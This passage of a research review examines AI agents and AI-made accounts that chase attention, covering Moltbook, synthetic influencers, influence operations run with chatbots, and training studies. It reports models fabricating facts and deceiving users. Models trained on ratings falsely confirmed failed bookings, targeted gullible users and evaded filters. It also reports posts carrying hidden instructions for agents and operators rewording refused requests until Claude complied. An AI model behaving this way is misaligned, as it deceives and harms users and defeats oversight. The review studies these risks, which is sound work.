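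Another way to collect votes was to post a lot. Zerhoudi and colleagues used language-model embeddings to extend human labels to 2.5 million posts and comments, and found that ten accounts wrote a fifth of everything labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. These accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, which the researchers see as a failure to penalise them. But the accounts wrote roughly 276,000 posts and comments, averaging about 0.3 upvotes each, compared with 0.9 across the whole sample. It is not known what instructions their operators gave them.

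In the largest campaign for visibility, four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of the 405,707 that Li had collected up to February 5. Nearly all of their comments that had dates were posted on February 5. The accounts concentrated on new posts with few votes, where an early comment is easy to see. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds.

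Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script, but also found their comments more varied than average, which could mean several operators. Either way, a person almost certainly organised the commenting. The 32% share is less certain, because Ayan counts 4.4 million comments on February 5 alone, which would put the four accounts' share of that day's comments at about 3%.

The X accounts that owners used to verify their agents don't show how common bot farms were. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 of these accounts, almost all linked to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of the accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many accounts like that.

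### Minting and promoting tokens

Ayan collected 2.19 million Moltbook posts from January 27 to March 29 and found that 62.8% were token operations rather than conversation, mainly under a scheme called MBC-20. To "mint" tokens, an agent published a short line of code naming a token and an amount. A separate website read the posts and credited the tokens to the agent. An operator who linked a crypto wallet could then claim them on the Base blockchain.

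On February 9, the busiest day for posting, 96% of the 371,221 posts were token operations. Only 8.2% of token-operation posts ever received a comment, compared with 61.3% of conversational posts. Minting agents could collect tokens without anyone reading their posts, whereas GOAT's holders needed Truth Terminal to mention their coin.

According to Ayan, outside developers introduced the scheme and human operators configured their agents to join it. Li's method still tends to classify such agents as autonomous. In one group of 156 posts about minting a token called CLAW, 64% came from authors who posted at regular intervals, as one would expect from agents following a standing instruction.

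Actual promotion was less common but still substantial. Riegler and Gautam found crypto content in 3,830 of 19,802 posts in January. These included launches of the tokens SHIPYARD and SHELLRAISER, which showed 100,397 and 87,674 upvotes. In posts up to April 14, Gautam and colleagues flagged 50,926, about 2% of the total, for phrases typical of pump-and-dump schemes, such as "to the moon". Their software matched words, so it would also have flagged jokes and warnings.

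Nobody has traced most of these posts to an operator's instruction, but one clue is the rise in promotional content, from 20.1% of posts before the shutdown to 28.0% after it. Operators had to reconnect their agents by hand, and those with something to sell may have done so most quickly.

On February 14, Moltbook told agents not to promote crypto in its main forum. Daily crypto posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. But the minting rush was already fading, and crypto's share of the forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. On February 25, the site added a puzzle for new posts and relaxed its rules on following. By the week after that, crypto's share had risen to 53.1%.

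### Messages aimed at other agents

Thehackerman's posts were among many that contained hidden or embedded instructions to agents. Riegler and Gautam found 506 such posts from January 28 to 31, or 2.6% of the total. Gautam and colleagues counted 9,247 by April 14, from 1,746 agents. That is only 0.35% of all posts, but closer to 1% if token operations are excluded and Ayan's proportion of them holds for this data. These counts come from matching word patterns, so they could include harmless posts about programming.

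An account named AdolfHitler wrote 17 of the 28 comments in the January data that contained commands for agents to run. In one, it also told readers that their hesitation was "trained compliance" and urged them to follow the account before the system talked them out of it. This would be manipulation if it were aimed at a person. Riegler says that people instructed this agent too.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) uses a much broader category, language that encourages other agents to act, and finds it in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Gautam and colleagues report that the riskier posts in that study drew more replies enforcing norms. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, classed only 0.01% of replies as disagreement, but their classifier was trained on human debates and may have missed polite warnings between assistants.

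Many of those 18.4% were probably ordinary tips, and no one has established how many came from an operator's instruction. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the agents' behavior as "delegated agency", meaning that people give them instructions but the agents respond to whatever they encounter. So a person could start a campaign that other people's agents continue. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents* reports a test in which researchers' posts led more than 1,000 agents to open a link within a week.

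Moltbook's own files had more measured effect than any member's message, so the site's staff were a kind of second operator for every agent. On February 8 they limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and average first-day activity fell from 33 actions to four. Around March 1 they rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Daily posts fell by almost half, from 33,868 to 17,616.

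### The sale to Meta and afterwards

Meta acquired Moltbook on March 10, 2026, according to Gautam and colleagues, who found no change in posting around that date. Posting had peaked on February 9, although Li wrote that month that the site had "largely wound down" by February 6.

Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had gone quiet by early March. But new agents kept arriving, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) counts 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to July 31. Comparing that total with the April archive suggests about 6,000 posts a day since mid-April, down from a median of about 20,000 in March and early April, though both collections probably missed some posts. Agents still seldom replied to those who had commented on their posts, and did so much less than people on Reddit.

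## AI influencers and account networks directed by people

People are known to have directed the accounts in this section, whereas on Moltbook researchers had to infer this from the timing of posts. People chose the goal, the audience and most of the tactics, and AI supplied the faces, the text or the timing. The accounts are a useful comparison because they show that what appears on them, such as a fake identity or a tear-jerking post, doesn't require an agent that pursues a goal by itself.

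### Finding a niche

A synthetic influencer is an invented person whose pictures come from an image model and whose operator runs the account as if the person existed. The operator posts free pictures and short videos on Instagram or TikTok and links the profile to a site where followers can pay for more, often nudes. This takes little skill. *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers* (Angelo, 2026) describes a product that inserts a user's invented character into existing videos.

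Because anyone can create an AI character, the hard part is getting noticed. Operators can use the recommendation algorithm to test characters for free. They post a character's videos, watch how widely the platform spreads each one, and then keep, change or drop the character. An operator can try ten characters and keep the one that works without understanding why it did.

404 Media's *Two Heads, Three Boobs* describes how synthetic influencers on Instagram changed as the market filled up. The first were generic attractive women. Operators then moved to niches such as redheads, and later to women with dwarfism, vitiligo or amputated limbs. Some gave their characters Down syndrome. A character with three breasts has more than 844,000 followers.

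The odd niches spread much like the false posts in the earlier illustration, except that many separate people, rather than one harness, do the copying.

### Valeria and Camelia

Valeria and Camelia are AI-generated conjoined twins who pose in bikinis on Instagram. Their account gained more than 260,000 followers in its first six weeks, and many of its videos had millions of views. Nothing on the account disclosed that the twins were AI-generated. The operator answered followers' questions in character, writing that the twins were 25, had grown up in Florida, got stares in public and had tried dating separately, which "did not go well."

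The operator was clearly trying to pass the twins off as real, but it is unknown how many followers believed it. 404 Media considers the account "obviously AI generated". Two posts on X about how absurd the account was drew more than 11 million views, so some people may have followed it for its absurdity.

The profile led to a paid Telegram channel with 225 subscribers, about one for every 1,150 followers. 404 Media estimates that the channel had made at least $2,652.75, apparently by multiplying 225 by $11.79, the price of the smallest package of Telegram's "stars". Joining took 692 of the 750 stars in that package, so the entry fees were worth about $2,450. Subscribers may have spent more inside the channel.

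### Emily Hart and the "cheat code"

In early 2026, a 22-year-old medical student in northern India used Google's Gemini chatbot to work out how to make money from AI-generated pictures of women. He created Emily Hart, a fictional blonde nurse who was shown ice fishing in a bikini and said she wanted "all illegals" deported. The student, who goes by Sam, told his story to Ej Dickson of Wired and later in KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, so most of the details are self-reported.

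Gemini advised Sam to give the character a personality as well as a pretty face, and suggested her name and biography. Accounts differ on who chose the audience. On the podcast, Dickson paraphrases Gemini as telling Sam to make "a MAGA girl". BroBible's *Female MAGA Influencer Revealed To Be Male Med Student Using AI*, which quotes Wired, reports that Sam offered several ideas and Gemini picked the conservative niche, calling it a "cheat code". According to IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI*, Gemini's reasons were that older conservative men have more money to spend and are more loyal to creators. Google replied that Gemini had simply answered a question about reaching a specific political audience.

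BroBible's version seems the most likely. Before he started, Sam had seen an AI-generated blonde soldier who posed with Donald Trump and had a huge following, and he "wanted to create that". The first messages to Emily, when her account was still fairly generic, came from pro-Trump men in their sixties and seventies. Gemini therefore endorsed a target that the soldier's account and Emily's messages already suggested.

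Sam did the optimising himself, in 30 to 60 minutes a day. He gained the first 1,000 followers in three weeks and about 14,000 more the following week. He found that divisive captions got the most engagement, so he wrote more of them, though he didn't believe what he wrote. His most successful technique was a video of a few seconds in which a picture of Emily in a swimsuit flashed past too quickly to see. Viewers replayed it four to six times to see the picture, and Instagram treated the replays as a sign of quality. These videos got 10,000 to 50,000 views, compared with 200 or 300 for ordinary ones. This is specification gaming by a person, because Sam raised Instagram's measure of video quality by making the picture hard to see.

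Sam also tried a liberal character with dyed red hair and a nose ring. It flopped, and commenters called it AI slop. He concluded that conservatives are easier to fool, but he made only one character for each side, and Dickson thought the liberal one was less developed.

Sam never labelled Emily as AI on Instagram. He says he told people who paid on Fanvue, a subscription site that allows synthetic characters, and that two or three replied that they had guessed and would support her anyway because she supported Trump. He made a few thousand dollars before Instagram banned the account for suspected "fraudulent activity", according to a post by Dickson that the Daily Dot quotes. Sam says Emily had about 15,000 followers. BroBible reports millions, but those were probably views.

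### Avatars before the midterms

The soldier Sam had seen may have been Jessica Foster, an invented woman in the US Army. Her Instagram account gained more than a million followers in four months, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. By April, The New York Times had identified at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated people promoting Trump, according to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026). Many soon vanished. Trump reposted content from at least one of the accounts, which featured a platinum-blond avatar spreading false claims about California's governor.

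It's unclear who runs the fake pro-Trump accounts. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches people about AI, thinks the operators want to create "an illusion of a consensus", quoted in The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). Emily Hart would have fitted that description, but her operator was a student who wanted money and disliked Trump. Some of the accounts have something to sell. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) found one whose profile linked to a shop selling Trump-themed artwork for up to $500.

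The strongest evidence of coordination is Hsu's (2026) report in the Times that the same characters appear on several accounts and that some of the accounts follow one another. The Republican National Committee told the Times it was not involved. Imitation could account for other similarities. If a chatbot gives everyone who asks Sam's question the same answer, many people will independently create the same blonde character, though nobody has checked how many of these operators asked a chatbot.

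*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business that pays human actors to perform scripts written with AI. The business's nearly identical, sensationalised videos attack Democrats and reach millions of viewers.

### Doublespeed's phones

Sam ran Emily Hart by hand. Doublespeed, a San Francisco startup, sells a similar service in bulk. It has received $1 million from Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder had also funded Truth Terminal. Maiberg (2025) reported in *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* that Doublespeed charges $1,500 to $7,500 a month. If the top price buys the 3,000 posts Maiberg mentions, each post costs $2.50.

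Zuhair Lakhani, one of the founders, explained the system in an interview that Morgan summarised in *How to Make Viral Content 100% Using AI in 2025*. A client describes a product and the people who might buy it, such as men aged 20 to 44. The software generates usernames, profiles and search terms. The client then picks a template, usually the format of a video that recently went viral, and the software produces variants of it. Posts go out from real phones because TikTok can detect software that imitates a phone. Each phone also swipes, comments and reposts so that its account looks human.

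Afterwards the system records views, likes, comments and shares, and uses them to choose formats and opening lines for the next posts. Larry's log of TikTok slideshows served the same purpose on a smaller scale. Lakhani says one client got 4.7 million views in under four weeks from 15 accounts, or about 313,000 per account. He gives no figures comparing the first posts with later ones, so it's hard to tell whether the feedback helped or the templates were good from the start.

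The best evidence of what the accounts did comes from a hacker. In December 2025, 404 Media reported that the hacker had been able to control more than 1,000 of the company's phones. According to Wilkins's *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram*, the hacker also supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. About half were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. One account, named Chloe Davis, had about 200 posts in which an AI-generated woman recommended a massage roller. Someone later broke in again and tried to make the accounts post memes calling the investor the "antichrist", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. Like the theft from aixbt, this shows that people can tell little about who controls an account from its posts.

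Andreessen Horowitz's page *Doublespeed* advertises "autonomous creators" that learn from every interaction. Lakhani described a less autonomous arrangement, in which AI does 95% of the work and a person does the rest. Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism* (July 2026), citing a New York Magazine profile, reported that the accounts still needed human input. It also repeated the company's claim of a waitlist of about 6,000 companies. Lakhani had earlier marketed his father's restaurant with a waitlist it didn't need, which grew to 6,000 people, so the company's figure may reflect his marketing more than demand.

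Other companies use similar characters with simpler setups. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, found AI-generated women crying on TikTok to promote apps for people on weight-loss drugs. If an agent had chosen to show them crying, it would look like a clear example of learned manipulation. Landymore (2026), in *Dating App Cofounder Bails After Scandal Over Using Fake AI-Generated Influencers*, reports that a cofounder of Goose, a gay dating app, left after a scandal over its use of AI-generated influencers.

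### Claude as a scheduler for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) described a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries outside the United States. Each account had a persona with a fixed political alignment. Claude wrote replies in the right language and prompts for image generators. It also decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post.

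These accounts gave Claude more freedom from moment to moment than any other human-directed accounts covered here. Claude chose how to serve its clients' political aims from much the same list of actions as the agents on Chirper.ai, but the clients had already set those aims and paid for the work.

Anthropic reports that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts, meaning that its personas interacted with them. The figure doesn't show how many people replied or changed their minds. Nothing went viral, which would be a failure for an agent told to maximise followers, but this operator seems to have preferred promoting moderate views steadily over a long period.

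Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces one network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network had about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts for commenting on the articles. The network used Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible engagement.

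A Turkish company sold a platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. Its dashboard let people set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

The most automated example came from a single operator in rural Bangladesh. One script prompted Claude in fixed batches, each producing 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts. The totals of 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts imply about 100 batches. A second script queued the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator wanted the stories "hot and aggressive" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which is unusually good evidence that the operator intended to deceive.

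Anthropic found that most of the influence content it uncovered in 2026 drew little or no real engagement. But it often catches influence operations before they have built an audience and can't see what happens to the posts after they leave Claude, so successful campaigns may be missing from its sample.

People have used models from Anthropic's competitors in similar ways. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT to pose as Americans and were probably staff at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The security firm Trend Micro found an operator whose scripts had Gemini play a patriotic American veteran. The operator was also promoting a crypto token.

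### Whose choice was it?

| Case | What people chose | What AI supplied | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeria and Camelia | Niche and sales channel | Pictures and videos | More than 260,000 followers in six weeks |
| Emily Hart | Goal, captions and the replay trick | Pictures, name, biography and advice on the niche | About 15,000 followers in a month |
| Doublespeed | Product, target customers, template and final edits | Profiles, images and variants | 4.7 million views for one client, by the founder's count |
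| Influence service of 2025 | Clients' political aims | Replies, and when to like, share or comment | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Party line, tone and target audience | Headlines, stories and image prompts | No evidence of wider reach |

The accounts in these cases used false identities, emotional appeals and copies of successful posts because people wanted them to. If false identities are as common on accounts that people direct as on accounts where an agent picks its own tactics, finding one doesn't help show whether a person or an agent chose it.

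A reader can understand a post correctly and still misjudge its creator's motive. Sam put Emily Hart, his AI-generated influencer, in a red Trump cap in nearly every picture. He liked the cap's effect on his audience, but political targeting was only part of his motive, because he also used the cap to deal with the image model's mistakes with hair. He put her in sunglasses at night because the model made mistakes with eyes.

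Observers can better tell whether an agent or a person decided what to post when they know the agent's instructions. Kyle Law's LinkedIn profile would have looked the same if Ratliff had written the Stanford degree into the prompt.

People directed these accounts, but the models influenced which audiences they reached. Gemini's recommendation contributed to Emily Hart's targeting, and Claude's choices determined which strangers heard from the 100 personas.

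There is also some evidence that a recent model could not have run such a network alone. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps of an influence campaign and could not effectively manage a network of personas by itself. Newer models may do better. The fully trained version refused the task from the start, so an operator who wanted its help would have had to disguise the task. The people behind the Malaysian platform did this with Claude, rewording the requests it had refused until they could continue building.

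## Experiments that reward models for winning an audience

On a real account, it is hard to tell what an audience target does to a model because human choices, press coverage and luck also affect the result. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the audience. Some train the model on the simulated reactions, while others change only the prompt. Most people who run agents can only change the prompt, so the training results apply to them less directly.

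### Two ways to train a model on likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. The title alludes to an essay on races to the bottom by the blogger Scott Alexander, who took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

In the social media task, the model gets a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail and must write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". It writes two competing posts, each after some reasoning. Twenty simulated readers then comment on both and choose one to like. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, using short biographies of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The readers see only the posts, so they can't check a number against the article. El and Zou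 used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

Their first method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the post that most readers liked, along with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other. Training then minimises this loss:

loss = −E[log π(*w* | *a*)]

Here *a* is the article, *w* is the winning post with its reasoning, and π(*w* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes *w* when given *a*. E is the average over the training examples. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the winners become more probable. The formula doesn't account for truth, so a winning post with an invented number counts as much as an accurate one.

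The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each reader wrote about the two posts:

loss = −E[log π(*w* | *a*)] − λ E[Σ log π(*t*ᵢ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

The two posts are *m*₁ and *m*₂, *t*ᵢ is the comment from reader *i*, and Σ sums over all 20 readers. El and Zou set λ, the weight on the comments, to 1. The comments may show why a post won, which likes alone can't. But with 20 comments for every winning post, the model mostly learns to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's reactions. El and Zou acknowledge that the model may then win partly by matching the readers' style.

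| Model | Training | Posts with an invented number | Relative change | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 1.66% | | |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 3.97% | +139.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 4.79% | +188.6% | 57.5% |
| Llama | None | 7.78% | | |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.64% | −14.7% | 52.8% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 5.53% | −28.9% | 52.4% |

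### The 188.6% rise in disinformation

The best-known result is that a "7.5% engagement boost" came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen with text feedback. The boost means the trained model won 57.5% of its contests with the untrained one, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

El and Zou used a narrow test for disinformation, in which GPT-4o checked whether each post introduced any number that was not in the article. This test would miss a made-up quotation and could flag a rounded figure. In one of their examples, the article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post says 80. The changed number is a fabrication, but it is weak evidence of an attempt to mislead anyone.

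The size of the rise also depends heavily on the starting rate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained Qwen had no information about its readers in either version, so its rate should have been about the same in both, but it was 1.66% in the first and 2.70% in the second. Text feedback again produced a rate of 4.79%, but this was now a rise of only 77.4%. Rejection fine-tuning reduced the rate by 11.9%.

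Llama invented fewer numbers after training, even though it won more often. El and Zou give an average rise of 71.1% across both models and both methods, but they averaged the percentage changes, which gives great weight to Qwen's low starting point. The average rate rose from 4.72% before training to 5.23% after, an increase of 11%.

Invented numbers can't explain most of Qwen's success either. Even if every post with an invented number won its contest, the other 95% of posts must still have won about 55% of theirs for the total to reach 57.5%. Something else about the posts, such as a livelier style, accounted for most of the success.

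The readers' choices alone also seem unlikely to have caused the increase in invented numbers. Choosing the better of two posts can at most double the share of posts with an invented number, and only if such posts never lose to accurate ones. Doubling 1.66% gives about 3.3%, which is less than either rate measured after training. The 1.66% may have been unusually low, as the second measurement suggests, or the model may have learned a broader habit, such as adding specific details, that also produced invented numbers.

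For the other two tasks, El and Zou's abstract combines results from different models or training methods. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation. The gain came from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language.

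Still, El and Zou measured five kinds of bad behaviour, and the rate rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. With the second set of readers, populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Training on approval seems to change what these models write in ways nobody asked for, but it doesn't reliably make them less truthful.

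### The graders and the human test

El and Zou checked GPT-4o's grading by reviewing 20 posts for each of the five behaviours, ten that GPT-4o had flagged and ten that it had not. For invented numbers in social media posts, they agreed with GPT-4o on nine of the ten flagged posts and nine of the ten others.

The behaviour is so rare that one missed post in ten would matter a great deal. If GPT-4o missed invented numbers in a tenth of the posts it passed, the true rates for Qwen would be roughly 11% before training and 14% after, an increase of about a fifth rather than 188.6%. Ten posts are too few to tell whether the miss rate is anywhere near a tenth.

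The grading instructions for the other behaviours are looser. For populism, GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". It might therefore flag an accurate summary of a candidate's biography if the biography is full of such phrases.

El and Zou also tested whether success with simulated readers carries over to people, but only for sales pitches by Llama trained with text feedback. Thirty-eight people made 925 choices between descriptions of 49 products and preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, close to its 55.9% in simulation. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, but about 19 people judged each pair of descriptions, so the evidence is weaker than 925 separate pairs would give.

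The test supports using simulated shoppers to predict which pitch people like. It provides almost no information about whether dishonesty sells, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's pitches, or one or two of the 49, as misrepresenting the product. Nobody tested the social media posts on people, and real readers might already know the story or reply with a correction.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the company rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

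### Users who reward harmful answers

A year earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied the thumbs-up as a reward, which AI companies can collect for free. They trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. After each batch of conversations, they updated the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then used the updated model for the next batch.

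| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

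The starting model had gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The false booking confirmations fairly clearly meet the functional definition of deception. They became more common because they got better ratings, and the user couldn't see the error message that would have exposed them.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Each user's background indicated whether they were independent or were gullible and too reliant on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

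A model can satisfy more users by targeting its responses. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice satisfies 98 users, encouraging everyone satisfies two, and telling the two groups apart lets a model satisfy all 100. A company that watches average satisfaction would see a small improvement, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

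The researchers built both the vulnerability and the clues to it into the simulation, so their result shows what a model can learn in training when such users exist, but not how often real users reward bad advice. They argue that a few such users are enough, which is plausible for any product with millions of users.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it raised the model's scores on safety tests, which could lead a developer to think the model was safer than it was. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in others the trained model used subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

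### What followed

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

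*PushGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes push notifications for videos, reports a similar concern. People click more when a notification names a celebrity or gives a specific number. When the developers tried reinforcement learning, they found that it could exaggerate this preference until the model added details that were not in the video. They have put off using it for now. The observation about numbers comes from real clicks and may explain why Qwen invented some.

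No other group appears to have repeated El and Zou's experiment directly. *Moloch's Bargain* is listed on the site of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In an early reply, an editor commenting on the Language Log post mocked the "spurious precision" of the 188.6%. The complaint has some merit, since the same final rate also corresponds to a rise of 77.4%.

The strongest later evidence comes from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrications easier to spot than in an open-ended post. The model argues for conviction over three turns, and a larger model playing the juror gives its probability of convicting after each. The reward is almost entirely the change in that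 probability.

With a juror whose belief began at 10%, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also became pushier, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". They fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, house selling and nutrition.

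This effect is much larger than the one El and Zou found, perhaps partly because Wei and colleagues trained their models through 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, whereas El and Zou made a single pass over one set of winners. The sceptical juror may also have given the models more to gain from fabrication, which was more common with that juror than with a neutral one. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, and the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

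Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. As training went on, the models accepted more of these claims as real evidence, and they made more mistakes when asked during the trial than outside it. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably confusion rather than deception. Asking a trained agent to check its own posts may not help an operator much.

Prompting was a weak remedy here too. A prompt that listed the forbidden tactics reduced them at first, but the effect faded during training. In some cases the model correctly identified a tactic as forbidden in its reasoning, then used it in its argument. Training the model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at doing so but hardly changed how it argued.

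Subtracting a penalty from the model's reward for each forbidden tactic it used worked best. This cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the model's persuasiveness also improved less. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model improved the trade-off. Coercive language declined more than distortion of the facts.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents in repeated bidding contests also drifted towards deceptive strategies without being told to deceive, and came up with justifications for them. The contests were text-only and may not capture how a bad reputation builds up over time. Such a reputation might restrain an agent with a long-lived account.

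A service that fine-tunes a model on its most successful posts is doing roughly what El and Zou did, and should compare posts with their sources before and after fine-tuning. Anyone else who runs an agent inherits the effects of the developer's training, including any training on user ratings. They can't undo those effects, but they can check the agent's posts for them.

### Ten campaign agents and a hashtag

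In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California and elsewhere built a simulated version of X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. They changed only what the agents knew and what their prompts told them to do. Ten agents received a prompt describing them as state-sponsored operatives who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

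The ten campaign agents worked at three levels of coordination. At the lowest, they knew only their goal. At the second, they also had a list of their teammates. At the third, they reviewed their results in private every five steps, and each proposed three tactics. A separate agent then ranked the five most popular tactics for everyone to follow.

| Measure | Goal only | List of teammates | Group strategy |
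|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average size of the chain a campaign post started | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that the list of teammates worked nearly as well as the strategy meetings, which is true of how often the agents re-shared each other. But the list produced a little under half of the total gain for the hashtag and about three fifths of the total gain in re-shares by ordinary users.

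They also say they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating. But the prompt with the list of teammates included the phrases "must actively coordinate" and "Coordination is not optional", so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from that of being ordered to help them. A fairer test would have included the list without the order.

The lowest level may have produced the more surprising result, because agents there chose teammates for 83% of their re-shares without knowing who their teammates were. Choosing accounts at random would have given about 18%, since only nine of the other 49 accounts belonged to teammates. The agents were probably drawn to posts with the hashtag they had to promote, which at first only the campaign used.

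The campaign gained more from its existing sympathisers than from new audiences. Ordinary users commented on campaign posts equally often at all three levels, and the mix of people who engaged did not broaden. In Orlando and colleagues' 2025 preprint, more than 80% of sympathetic users had adopted the hashtag after seeing ten campaign posts. Opponents took longer, and users who adopted the hashtag did not necessarily agree with the campaign.

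The preprint covered three runs at each level, and the published version covers ten. But the hashtag percentages, their margins, and the numbers of re-shares by ordinary users are identical in both. Those rows of the table probably still come from the original three runs, so they deserve less confidence than the others.

The pattern was similar in a larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of which worked for the campaign. The overlap in what campaign agents re-shared rose from 0.28 to 0.32 and then 0.40, and the average chain grew from 2.22 posts to 2.67 and then 2.71. The network was much sparser because each agent had a 4% chance of acting at each of 300 steps, or about 12 turns in all.

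In Ballon (2026), *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, co-author Luca Luceri calls automated propaganda "already technically possible", but acknowledges that the study was a simulation. Mythos Preview needed far more human direction in Anthropic's tests than the USC agents did, but the USC agents had an easier task because they didn't have to open accounts or avoid suspension, and a fifth of the network was on their side.

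These agents were following their instructions, so their behaviour isn't evidence that models start producing propaganda on their own when they seek attention. It does suggest that someone who runs a network of accounts can replace a detailed script with a goal and a list of names. Smaller models often failed to write usable campaign posts, but this is becoming less of an obstacle as they improve.

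### AI accounts on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

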